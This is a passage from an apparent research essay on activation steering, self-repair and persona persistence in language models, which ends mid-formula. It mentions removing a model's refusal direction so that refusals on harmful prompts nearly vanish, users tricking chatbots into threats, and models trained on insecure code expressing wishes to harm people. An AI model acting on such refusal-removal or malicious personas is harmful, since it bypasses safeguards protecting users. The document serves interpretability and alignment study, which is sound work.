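# Self-repair and return to baseline character under activation steering

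## What steering changes, and what a return to baseline would mean

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs by adding a vector to the numbers that pass between its layers. The model might become more cheerful, refuse more requests, or bring up an unrelated subject. Its weights, which training set, do not change. Researchers use steering both to control models and to study them. Its effects do not always last. Later layers can undo part of the change, and some models stop partway through a steered answer and return to the question. Personas that a user assigns by instruction also fade over a long conversation. One interpretation is that a model has a character of its own, which steering covers but does not replace. Evaluating this interpretation requires some understanding of what steering changes inside the network and of what "going back" means, since people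 use the phrase for at least four different things.

### How a transformer builds an answer

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long vector called the residual stream, and a stack of layers updates that vector one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token's vector by itself. Neither part overwrites the stream. Both add to it. Without its indices for token position, the update rule that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) give in *The Hydra Effect* is

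hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the stream after layer l, aₗ is what attention wrote and mₗ is what the MLP wrote. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A further function turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks one token.

That token joins the text and the whole computation runs again for the next one, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. Each pass uses the results of earlier passes through attention. At every layer, the network computes a key and a value from each token's stream. For the newest token, it also computes a query, compares the query with all the earlier keys, and averages the values, weighted by how well their keys match. The keys and values of old tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead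 of computing them again. This cache matters for what remains after steering stops.

### The steering equation

Steering interferes with the running sum. At a chosen layer the operator replaces h with

h' = h + αv

which is the form in which *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) gives it. Here v is the steering vector and α its strength. One early recipe for v, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), takes two prompts that stand for opposite properties, such as love and hate, runs the model on both, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Many later methods average such differences over large sets of examples.

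Every layer above the chosen one now receives h' where it would have received h, and may write something different as a result. Because layers only add, the difference this makes at the end of the stack splits neatly in two:

h'(end) − h(end) = αv + (changes in what the later layers write)

The operator controls only αv. Later layers compute with the steered activations, so their writes can change too. Those changes amplify the steering if they point in the same direction as v and cancel some of it if they point against it. A vector can also have most of its effect through these changes.

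The effect of steering depends heavily on the vector's strength and where it is added, and papers differ in how they set both. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a method that makes reasoning models check their work less, scales the vector to the state it joins, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the state itself. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four usual places to add the vector: all the prompt's tokens, only its last token, all the answer's tokens, or all tokens in both. On a Gemma model, the largest factor it used was 3 when adding the vector everywhere and 50 when adding it only at the prompt's last token. Part of the reason is that repeated interventions compound across layers and time steps until the text suffers, as *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes. A claim that a model "resisted" a vector of strength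 5 therefore means little without knowing where the vector was added.

### Taking a component away

Much of the evidence on how networks respond to interference comes from ablation, the opposite of steering. Ablation removes a component's contribution to the sum, such as one layer's attention output, and puts something else in its place.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is simple, but zero has no special meaning for an activation, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out. If a component's output normally hovers around some constant, the later layers have been trained around that constant and may never have received zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on some other text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers these two because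 they delete what varies from text to text and leave what is constant, which keeps the model nearer its usual activations. For example, if every text in the set asks which sport some athlete plays, mean ablation of a layer will tend to remove the part of its output that depends on the athlete and keep the part about sport in general.

McGrath and colleagues used factual prompts of this sort (one is about Honus Wagner, and its answer is baseball). They replaced a layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. Single replacements gave noisy results, but on average they reduced the layer's own contribution to the model's preferred answer to about zero, as an ablation should.

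Ablation and steering can both push a network into states that never arose in training, so a change in the later layers may be a reaction to an unfamiliar state rather than repair. Ablation removes information from the residual stream, whereas additive steering leaves the original activation h in the sum, and anyone who knows αv can subtract it at that layer to recover h. In this limited sense, steering always covers h rather than replacing it. Because that is true of any model and any steering vector, it can't settle anything about character.

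### Baseline character

Baseline character is the pattern of traits and dispositions a model shows when nobody intervenes on its activations. It is defined by procedure, as whatever the same weights produce from the same text without the steering vector. It remains open whether anything that deserves to be called a self produces this pattern.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the baseline of three open models by giving each 240 questions that different personalities would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered the set five times, four times under bland system prompts such as "Respond as yourself" and once with no system prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per model. They compared activations on these answers with activations during role-play to obtain the Assistant Axis, a direction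 that tracks how far a model is in its default assistant persona. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, use a simpler baseline, the same model with no persona in its system message. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models using steering vectors for character traits, concludes that a model's defaults track its training, which implies that different training would have produced a different baseline character.

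The baseline also shifts during a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that unsteered models drift from their default persona when a user is in emotional distress or presses the model to reflect on its own workings. A steered model at the fortieth turn should therefore be compared with the unsteered model at the fortieth turn of a similar conversation, not the first. Luz de Araujo and colleagues made this kind of comparison by putting the persona-free versions through the same long series of user questions.

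### Four things that people call reversion

The quickest kind of reversion happens inside a single pass, when later layers offset a change made in an earlier one. In the equation above, the changes in the later writes point against αv. Researchers call the corresponding effect after an ablation self-repair. A footnote in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) gives an example from steering. The project steered a model to generate 400,000 documents with a hidden pattern, and an early experiment showed that when the model was steered at only one layer, later layers could undo the change. The project fixed this by adding the vector at other layers as well. The footnote is only a passing remark, so it is weak evidence.

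Recovery within an answer takes place over many forward passes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added a vector for an irrelevant topic at every token a model generated. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes drifted onto that topic, broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the vector was still being added. They call this endogenous steering resistance, or ESR. They found no such restarts among 7,892 unsteered control answers. The model returns to its baseline subject matter by interrupting and correcting itself, which it did not do in its baseline answers to those prompts, so "return to baseline" is a slightly awkward description.

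A return to baseline over many turns is slower still. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave seven models fictional personas, including HAL 9000, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. As the conversations went on, the models' answers came to resemble the ones they gave with no persona. The personas came from written instructions rather than changes to the activations, so this experiment can't show whether the effect of a steering vector fades in the same way.

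Finally, the operator can stop adding the vector, and the behaviour returns to baseline. In the other three cases, the intervention is still present, either as a vector in the residual stream or as an instruction in the context.

This report also sets aside recovery produced by further training. Some forms of steering can be built into a model's weights, and Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether they survive fine-tuning. They removed the direction that governs refusal from five models, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 0.90 to 0.06, and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary example answers. Refusal rose to 0.61, although the training had reversed almost none of the weight edit. By their account, steering that adds a constant vector cannot be built into the weights.

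### What remains after the vector is gone

The model returns to baseline when steering is switched off because its weights have not changed. A trained model is a function f(x; θ) that takes the text so far, x, and uses the weights, θ, to compute probabilities for the next token. Steering replaces it with a different function, f(x; θ, αv). When α is zero, h' equals h at the chosen layer, every later layer receives its usual input, and the function is exactly f(x; θ) again. This argument does not depend on the model having a character, and it applies equally to a network with random weights, which has no meaningful traits to return to.

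The exception is the context x and the software's cache of it. Words that the model wrote under steering stay in the context, and later passes process them like any other words. The cache also still holds keys and values that the network computed from steered states. Starting a new conversation clears both. Reprocessing the old text without the vector gives a clean cache, but the words written under steering remain in the context.

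Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used this difference to measure the two leftovers separately. A model wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7". While it worked on one of the two, they added a vector for positive or negative feeling. They then switched the vector off, asked which zone the model would continue in, and measured the gap in log-probability between the two labels. When they reprocessed the transcript without steering, models still leaned towards the zone with the happier descriptions, so the words alone had an effect. The lean was generally stronger with the original cache in place, though the words were identical. In a second design, the model wrote all its passages unsteered, and they added the vector only while the network built the cache. The effect of the cache remained at a similar size,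 and random vectors of equal length had much less effect. The cache effect was robust in five of the seven open models they tested.

A preference between two arbitrary labels is much narrower than a personality, and the experiment gives no reason to think that brief steering leaves a new character behind. It does show that, within one conversation, a model whose steering has been switched off can differ from one that was never steered. Zhu and Zhu (2026) found similar persistence across four models and five tasks in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Steering only the first token or the first five tokens of an answer often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, including effects on the format of a final answer that came only after a stretch of reasoning. They say their experiments cannot show whether the altered states or the generated words carry the effect forward. Berg and Kaiser's results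 suggest that both could contribute.

Within a single forward pass, a steering vector seems to leave less behind. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an experiment on simple word tasks that added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers between had written. In all fourteen cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came late in the network, from around block 22 in Qwen and between blocks 18 and 25 in Llama. Through most of the layers, then, the network had not turned the vector into anything that could produce the effect without it.

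Whether a model returns fully to baseline after steering is switched off does not show whether it has a hidden character. Resistance that begins while steering is still active needs a separate explanation, because unchanged weights do not guarantee that later layers will counteract a vector, that an answer will return to the question, or that a persona will fade over a hundred turns. A network could just as well carry the change through to the last token. Each of these effects needs its own explanation. Does any of them require a character that persists while steering masks it?

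## The view that steering covers a character that stays in place

On the overlay view, a steered model keeps its baseline character, and the vector only stops that character from showing. This is a natural reading of the transcript in which Llama-3.3-70B explains probability through standing and sitting positions, breaks off, apologises and starts again. Still, nobody who works on steering seems to have defended it as a thesis about character. The closest is Hodgeson (2026), *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, a post for AE Studio, where most of the ESR team works. Hodgeson describes models that catch themselves going off topic, and a robustness that comes from "internal computations rather than external guardrails". That is a claim about self-monitoring, and a network with no real character could still have a mechanism that checks whether an answer is on topic. McKenzie and colleagues compare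 ESR with the way people notice a distraction and pull their attention back, which concerns attention rather than character. The case for the overlay view therefore has to rely on arguments that people made for other purposes.

### What speaks for it

Training built the baseline character through many small changes to the weights, and a steering vector leaves those weights as they are. It would be surprising if a vector that an operator can make from two prompts erased that character. The old behaviour also returns in a new conversation without the vector, so whatever produces it must have stayed in the weights while the model was steered.

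Some models also recover while the steering vector is still applied. An overlay theorist would argue that if steering had replaced the original character, nothing would be left to resist the change. Larger models may be harder to steer. McKenzie and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ali and co-authors, who found that contrastive activation addition, a steering method that averages over many examples, becomes less effective as models grow. Someone who already believes that steering only covers a model's character can take this to mean that larger models have firmer characters.

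These arguments vary greatly in strength. The one from the weights is certain, but it holds for every network. Recovery would be stronger evidence, but McKenzie and colleagues saw it in only 3.8% of steered answers from one model and in fewer than 1% from four smaller ones. Their vectors also pushed the models towards an irrelevant subject rather than another personality. Nor do they know whether the ability to recover developed in pretraining, when a network learns to continue text of every kind, or in the later training that turns it into an assistant. If it developed in pretraining, it would be odd to credit it to the assistant's character, which did not yet exist.

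### Masks and finks

Character traits are dispositions, or close to it. An honest person is still honest while asleep, and what makes this true has something to do with what they would say if you woke them and asked. The simplest theory of dispositions makes that the whole story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed some version of it:

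An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if it were the case that C.

By this test, a successfully steered model has lost its baseline character, because it doesn't give the baseline answer when asked the question. The overlay view therefore requires a kind of disposition that an object can have without showing it in the right circumstances.

Philosophers have described many cases in which an object has a disposition that doesn't show when tested. A glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, yet most people would say that it is still fragile, which is why somebody packed it. Johnston (1992) called this sort of interference masking, and Bird (1998) called the thing that interferes an antidote. A few years before Bird, Martin described a similar-looking case in which the disposition itself is removed. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity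 when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device, which he called an electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch a live wire and makes the wire dead at that moment. The wire was live until then, but nobody could ever get a current out of it.

The packing blocks the process by which a blow would break the glass, but the glass stays fragile. The electro-fink removes the disposition itself. The two cases differ in whether the causal basis, the property that combines with the stimulus to produce the effect, stays in place. For the glass, this is something about its molecular structure, which packing doesn't alter. On the overlay view, then, a steering vector works like packing and not like a fink.

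Choi and Gundersen reject the usual verdict on the glass. They maintain that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, and has only the more complicated disposition to break when struck in the absence of packing. Applied to steering, their position would be that the steered model isn't disposed to give its baseline answers, only to give them in the absence of the vector. This is hard to dispute, but everyone in the debate about steering already believes it. To claim more, defenders of the overlay view must hold that the model still has its baseline character while it is being steered.

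The best support for this view is the idea that dispositions are intrinsic, which means that two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Many philosophers share this idea, and Lewis used it against defences like Choi and Gundersen's. Suppose two machines run copies of the same weights, and on one of them a few lines of surrounding software add a vector at layer 33. If the software isn't part of the model, the copies are duplicates, so the steered copy has the same character as the unsteered one.

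Some dispositions don't behave like this. Shoemaker gives the example of a key that can open his front door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses its disposition to open that door, although its metal hasn't changed. McKitrick adds weight, vulnerability and visibility as dispositions that depend on an object's surroundings. A castle, for example, may become vulnerable when somebody drains the moat. It isn't obvious whether a language model's character resembles fragility or vulnerability. Nor is it obvious that the software that adds the vector lies outside the model, since software also runs the layers.

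The packing analogy also does not explain recovery during steering. The fragility of packed glass does not push against the foam. If steering masks a character in this way, we should expect the character to return when the vector is removed, but we have no reason to expect it sooner. Recovery while the vector is still applied suggests something more like a compressed spring, which exerts a force the whole time. The overlay view therefore has an inert version and an active version. The inert version predicts no resistance to steering, and the unchanged weights support it. The active version holds that the baseline character itself resists, which the unchanged weights do not show, so it needs separate evidence.

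### Weights or activations

Whether steering leaves the basis of a model's character intact depends on what that basis is. If it is the weights, which steering doesn't change, then steering masks the character and the inert version of the overlay view is true.

Now suppose that the character consists in the activations. One reason to think so is that the same weights can produce a helpful assistant in one conversation and HAL 9000 in another, so the difference between the two lies in the text and the activations it produces. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis is a direction in those activations. But activations exist only while the network is processing something, and the vector alters them as soon as they appear. This makes steering look like Martin's device, because it changes what the character consists in just when the character would show. On this account steering alters the character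 and does not merely cover it.

Someone who holds the overlay view could answer that the original activation is still a term in the steered sum. But no later layer receives that activation on its own, and by the last layer an experimenter would have to run the model again without the vector to get the baseline state.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) define a disposition's causal basis as the property that, together with the characteristic stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. By this definition, the weights look like a better candidate than the activations for the basis of a model's character. The weights and the text together determine the probabilities of every next token, as long as nobody intervenes. The activations come in between, like a crack running through glass, which is part of how the glass breaks but not why it was fragile beforehand. If the activations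 were the basis, a model would also have no character between prompts, which is a strange result if character is supposed to last.

Some interventions, though, can be made in either the activations or the weights. An operator can remove a direction from the residual stream after every component has written to it, or edit the weights once so that no component can write along that direction, as Glass and colleagues did to reduce refusals. Either way the stream never contains the direction, and the two models give the same answers to everything. But if the weights are the basis for judging character, the first model has a masked character and the second has a changed one. "The character stays in place" then describes where the change is stored and how easily somebody could undo it. That can matter a great deal to an engineer, but it is quite different from what people have in mind when they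 suspect that a steered model is still itself underneath.

### The same weights carry the other characters

The overlay theorist can argue that the baseline character remains under steering because its basis is the weights, which steering doesn't change. Even if the weights are its basis, the view has a worse problem: the same argument applies to every other persona the model can play. The weights are also the basis of the model's HAL 9000, which a written instruction can bring out, so HAL also remains while an operator steers the model towards cheerfulness. So does every villain, poet and customer-service agent the model could play, and they all remain without steering too. When the operator switches the vector off, the steered character remains in the same sense as the baseline character did during steering. If all these characters are always in place, being in place doesn't make any one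 of them the model's own.

The obvious reply is that the baseline character appears far more easily. The model needs an instruction to play HAL, but it plays the assistant under almost any ordinary prompt, or with no system prompt at all. Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions fits this reply. One thing can be more disposed to break than another, which a single yes-or-no conditional can't capture, so they ask whether the object would produce the effect in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A steel bar will also break if you hit it hard enough, but we call glass fragile because many more blows would break it.

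Defining the baseline as the character that appears most often does pick out one character, and the overlay view would be hard to defend without such a definition. But the baseline then depends on which situations are counted. Lu and colleagues found that unsteered models drifted from the default when a user was in distress, so a sample with many such conversations would give a somewhat different baseline. Someone who thinks steering moves a model from its default persona to another could also accept this definition, because it establishes only that the default is the most frequent persona, not that it lies beneath the others.

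*Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, by Handfield and Bird, gives a reason to doubt that the baseline is the model's real disposition and HAL something that interferes with it. The paper discusses a puzzle from Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein about what makes it true that a person follows one rule, such as addition, when they also have standing tendencies to make mistakes. Some philosophers had answered that the person has a plain disposition to follow the rule, which finks or antidotes sometimes keep from showing. Handfield and Bird reply that this fails because at least some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and belong to the person as much as the supposed true one does. Their claim is contested, and Clarke, Fara and several others have criticised the related view that an object's own intrinsic properties cannot fink its dispositions. But it fits language models well,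 because the capacity to be HAL is as permanent and as internal to the weights as the capacity to be the assistant.

A steering vector passes Handfield and Bird's test for a genuine mask because it is neither permanent nor internal. But the vector usually comes from the model's own activations, and the fluent gloomy or flattering text it produces draws on abilities the model acquired in training. Packing around a glass neither adds a tendency to the glass nor releases one it already has, whereas steering towards a trait often seems to release an existing tendency. Steering may therefore be more like an outside nudge that lets one of the model's own dispositions prevail over another, which leaves open the question of which is the real one.

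An active version of the overlay view could still answer this objection. Models might return to the assistant in particular, whatever character the conversation had set up, which would give the assistant a status that HAL lacks. A fair test would be to instruct a model to be HAL and then steer it off topic. If it corrects itself and carries on as HAL, then self-correction restores whatever the context asked for. The overlay view would gain some support if the model came back as the assistant instead.

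### A patient whose mania had a switch

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a stimulator in the chest, which doctors can control from outside the body. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, but it occasionally changes a patient's mood and behavior too. Because doctors can turn off the current, the treatment resembles adding and removing a steering vector more closely than most medical interventions do.

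Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, reported the case that ethicists discuss most on this question. Three years after his stimulation began, a 62-year-old Dutch man entered hospital in a manic state. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and had run up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms grew so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms, so he could live either in a nursing home with a clear mind or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move. The doctors judged him competent without stimulation and asked him to choose while he was in that state, and he chose the stimulator and the ward.

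Adjusting the device showed that the mania depended on the current, and that three years of stimulation had not destroyed his capacity for insight. The capacity came back, so it must still have been there. This is a sound argument about capacities, and it matches the argument from unchanged weights. Leentjens and colleagues concluded that current ethical thinking had not reckoned with treatments that can switch competence on and off. They gave the unstimulated man the decision because he was able to make it, which is different from holding that he was the true self and the manic man a covering.

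Glannon comes close to the opposite of the overlay view. In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon asks how much change a person's narrative identity can absorb, meaning the traits and experiences that make up a distinctive life story. If the mania disrupts the patient's desires, beliefs and emotions badly enough, Glannon writes, he "seems to become a different person once the stimulator is turned on". But the manic patient can probably still remember what it was like to lose control of his body and feel the relief of having it back, and Glannon thinks this may be enough continuity for him to remain the same person in a weaker sense. Glannon sets aside numerical identity, the bare fact that this is the same individual as before, because a minimal set of properties satisfies it. For a model, unchanged weights settle something like numerical identity. Whether a character persists is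 closer to the question about narrative identity, which Glannon answers by looking at memory, desire and experience during stimulation, not at what would return after it.

Kraemer suggested that the patient may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic when stimulated and regarded his life without it as alienating, which would reverse the overlay picture. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that this rests on Kraemer's interpretation and that only the patient's own testimony could support it. The objection seems right. Glannon's explanation, that immobility was the greater of two evils for the patient, needs no theory of which self was real. But Richter's objection also applies to the reverse reading, since we have no testimony from the patient that his unstimulated state was the authentic one.

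Other cases don't settle the question either. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?* mentions patients and relatives who speak of a second birth, others who no longer feel like themselves, and many cases in which nobody observes any change in personality. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) describes disagreement among ethicists about whether stimulation changes personality or identity at all. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) judges authenticity by a person's values over time and separates the authenticity of values from that of traits. On such an account, a trait isn't authentic merely because it appears when the device is off.

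Brain stimulation is an imperfect comparison for steering. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, point out that turning off the current removes most of its influence but doesn't return the brain tissue to its original state. The electrodes leave scars, the neurons may undergo small lasting changes, and some effects take hours to wear off. A model returns exactly to its original state in a fresh conversation without steering, so reversibility is, if anything, better established for steering than for brain stimulation.

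Meier and D'Sa nevertheless don't treat the switched-off state as authoritative. They describe a fictional woman, Margaret, whose seizures make complex decisions difficult unless her stimulator is on, so switching it on gives her the capacity to choose. For patients who are competent with the device on or off, they recommend asking about a treatment in both states. If the answers agree, the stimulation had no influence on the preference. If they differ, Meier and D'Sa offer five strategies doctors can use to resolve the discrepancy.

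## Two rival views: general compensation, or a change of persona

Two other explanations of resistance don't assume a character that persists under steering. On the compensation view, networks offset disturbances of every kind, and resistance to a steering vector is one example. On the persona view, a model can produce many characters but has no underlying one. Steering moves it from its default character to another, and it returns when the text so far makes the default more likely again. The two views are compatible, because the first is about a network's internal mechanisms and the second is about what a model's character is.

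### Offsetting where character plays no part

The best evidence for the compensation view comes from tasks that don't involve the model's persona. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer while their model was recalling an athlete's sport, a later layer compensated for part of the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, and measured the result on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. Rushing and Nanda note that the effect was first reported in a grammatical task where GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to" with the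 right name, here "Anna".

None of these models was trained as an assistant. They continue text in whatever voice it already has, so an assistant persona resisting change can't explain their self-repair.

Instruction-tuned models need checking too, because a defender of the overlay view could reply that the models people steer have had further training and may work differently. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families on judging whether statements were true. Each model contained counterweights, components that push against the verdict even when nobody intervenes and push less as the signal behind the verdict weakens. The paper also reports that the base versions, from before instruction training, responded in the same way. In these four families, the counterweights therefore seem to have come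 from pretraining.

If a network offsets disturbances in general, seeing it offset a disturbance to its character is no evidence about the character. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that character contributes nothing. Later training might have strengthened some forms of compensation, so that the network corrects changes to an assistant's manners better than changes to its knowledge of baseball. To test this, an experimenter would have to steer towards a trait and towards something neutral, at matched strength, and see whether the later layers offset the trait more.

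The evidence also comes mostly from ablation, not steering. Ahmad and colleagues partly address this by placing ablation and strong steering on a single scale, on which a counterweight's opposition grows in proportion to the disturbance and then levels off. A counterweight should therefore resist steering along the signal it responds to until the vector becomes too strong for it to counter. But some steering directions may have no counterweight.

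The compensation view has more trouble explaining models that correct themselves in words, because self-repair within a single forward pass can't account for a reaction to text the model has already written. A defender of the view could plausibly argue that models may have learned this from human text, since people often correct themselves in writing. But that would be a separate mechanism, and evidence about attention heads doesn't support it.

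### Why networks repair damage they never meet

Networks compensate surprisingly well for the removal of attention heads, given that ordinary training doesn't remove them. This ability doesn't depend on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without any form of dropout, including the kinds that skip whole layers. Dropout might still strengthen self-repair in networks that use it, because it trains them to work with parts missing.

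Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Before a model computes its output scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. An attention head often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The factor falls to S′, and the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda work out what happens to the score of the correct next token when nothing but this rescaling can respond:

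Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Here "score" is the token's original score, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds directly to the score. Suppose the score was 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02 after the ablation. The first term is then +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed what it does.

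Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects to this rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues, who replaced a signal with its opposite rather than removing it, found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Adding a steering vector usually makes the stream longer, so the division shrinks the contributions of both the vector and the original activation, and doesn't favour the baseline.

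A more ambitious explanation is iterative inference, the idea that each layer refines one running guess about the next token. Rushing and Nanda offer preliminary evidence for it but call it speculative. A technique called the logit lens makes the idea easier to picture. It applies the model's last step, the one that turns the stream into scores, to the stream at some middle layer, and so gives a provisional prediction. For a toy version, suppose that the text supports a score of T for the right token, that the guess after layer l is xₗ, and that every layer closes a fraction c of the remaining gap:

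xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + c(T − xₗ₋₁)

If each layer removes a fraction c of the remaining error, an ablation that shifts the model's guess by d leaves an error of d(1 − c)ⁿ after n layers. With c at 0.1, ten layers reduce the error to about 35% of its original size. The layers need no training on ablated activations to do this, because they reduce whatever error is present, and an ablation increases that error.

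The toy model also suggests why a counterweight would operate in an undamaged model. Each layer writes c(T − x), which decreases as x rises, with or without an intervention, and turns negative if the guess overshoots what the text supports. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the model's most likely token. Those layers may be correcting overconfidence, but this is speculation.

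Iterative inference could work for or against steering. If a vector changes only the running guess, later layers can pull the guess back towards T. But later layers compute T from the same stream the vector has altered, so a vector that changes how the network represents the subject of the text, or the person speaking, may move T itself. The later layers would then refine the steered answer.

One can also think of a residual network as an ensemble of many paths. Because each layer adds to the stream, a signal can go through a layer or around it. Two layers give four routes and n layers give 2ⁿ, and removing one layer closes half of them. The other half still work, which helps to explain why deleting a layer is rarely catastrophic. (Strictly, one can divide the output among the routes like this only if the layers are linear, and they aren't.)

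The picture of many paths explains robustness better than self-repair. The surviving routes would carry just what they carried before, so removing a layer wouldn't by itself make any later component contribute more. A later component's contribution can rise only if some of the closed routes ran through a counterweight and were working against the answer. The picture therefore needs counterweights to account for self-repair, and it doesn't explain why training produces them.

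### Role play with nobody behind the role

The persona view is older than most of the research on steering resistance. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a language model that continues a script. A hidden prompt introduces a character, usually a friendly and knowledgeable assistant, and gives some sample dialogue. The model then produces what such a character would plausibly say next. The conversation adds to the character's brief description and can overwrite it, so a user can lead the model into a very different role, with or without meaning to.

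Shanahan and colleagues think that even describing the model as an actor playing a role gives it too settled an identity. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model asked to "think of" an object doesn't choose one and just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If you give up, ask for the object and then regenerate the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which couldn't happen if it had picked one at the start. They believe that the model similarly supports a distribution of characters consistent with the text so far, and that each new piece of text narrows this distribution.

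It follows, in their view, that no character is the real one. Users who trick a chatbot into making threats show that the underlying model can produce nasty characters, but they haven't exposed an entity with plans of its own. It is "role-play all the way down". By the same reasoning, a model has no true self for steering to hide or for a return to the assistant character to reveal. This view also suggests a test. If moderate steering only shifts the distribution over characters, regenerating the same steered answer many times should give the default character in some attempts and the steered character in others. The rare recoveries that McKenzie and colleagues recorded would fit this, but they would also fit several other explanations.

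Shanahan and colleagues concentrate on base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. People mostly steer models that have had this training, so the persona view also needs to explain where the default persona comes from and how firmly training fixes it.

### Where the default comes from

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the assistant started out as a badly underspecified character. When developers first trained models to speak as a helpful AI, the pretraining text contained no such AI to imitate. Prompts and training settled only part of how it should behave. The rest came gradually, as people wrote about these assistants and their writing entered the training data of later models. If this is right, there may not be much of an original character beneath a steered model's behavior.

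Commenters on *the void* disagreed about how far post-training determines a model's character. One, evhub, argued that it overwhelms whatever the pretraining text suggests about AI. In evhub's hypothetical example with one good and one bad persona, more text about misbehaving AI might shift the balance by a couple of bits, whereas post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure. Another commenter replied that many different characters would behave identically throughout training, so this pressure can't select between them.

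A third commenter's objection matters more for steering. Reinforcement learning had once left a model ending its stories in wedding parties, and the commenter pointed out that such a model no longer has to predict where a story is going, so it can set up the party well in advance. If training has fixed the assistant's character in the same way, a model may not be inferring that character afresh from each conversation. A return to the default would then depend more on the weights and less on the context. This is close to the active version of the overlay view, but it doesn't require a second character on top.

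### Persona selection

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most developed version of the persona view in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, though they don't claim to have originated the view. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Formally, the model starts post-training with a probability distribution over possible Assistants, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example makes the versions that would have given that response more probable. The result is still a distribution, so the contents of a conversation can shift it further.

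Their evidence comes largely from surprising effects of training. For example, models trained to write insecure code can go on to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. They also cite 2025 work by Wang and co-authors, who found an internal feature in GPT-4o that controls much of this misbehaviour. The feature is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, which suggests that the malice came from characters the model had already learned. Steering also fits the account, since pushing a model away from the Assistant along the Assistant Axis seems to make it stop identifying as an AI.

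Their probabilistic account also gives a way to think about returns. Suppose that a model has only two characters, its default and the one that a steering vector favours. The log-odds of the default are then roughly

b + e − s

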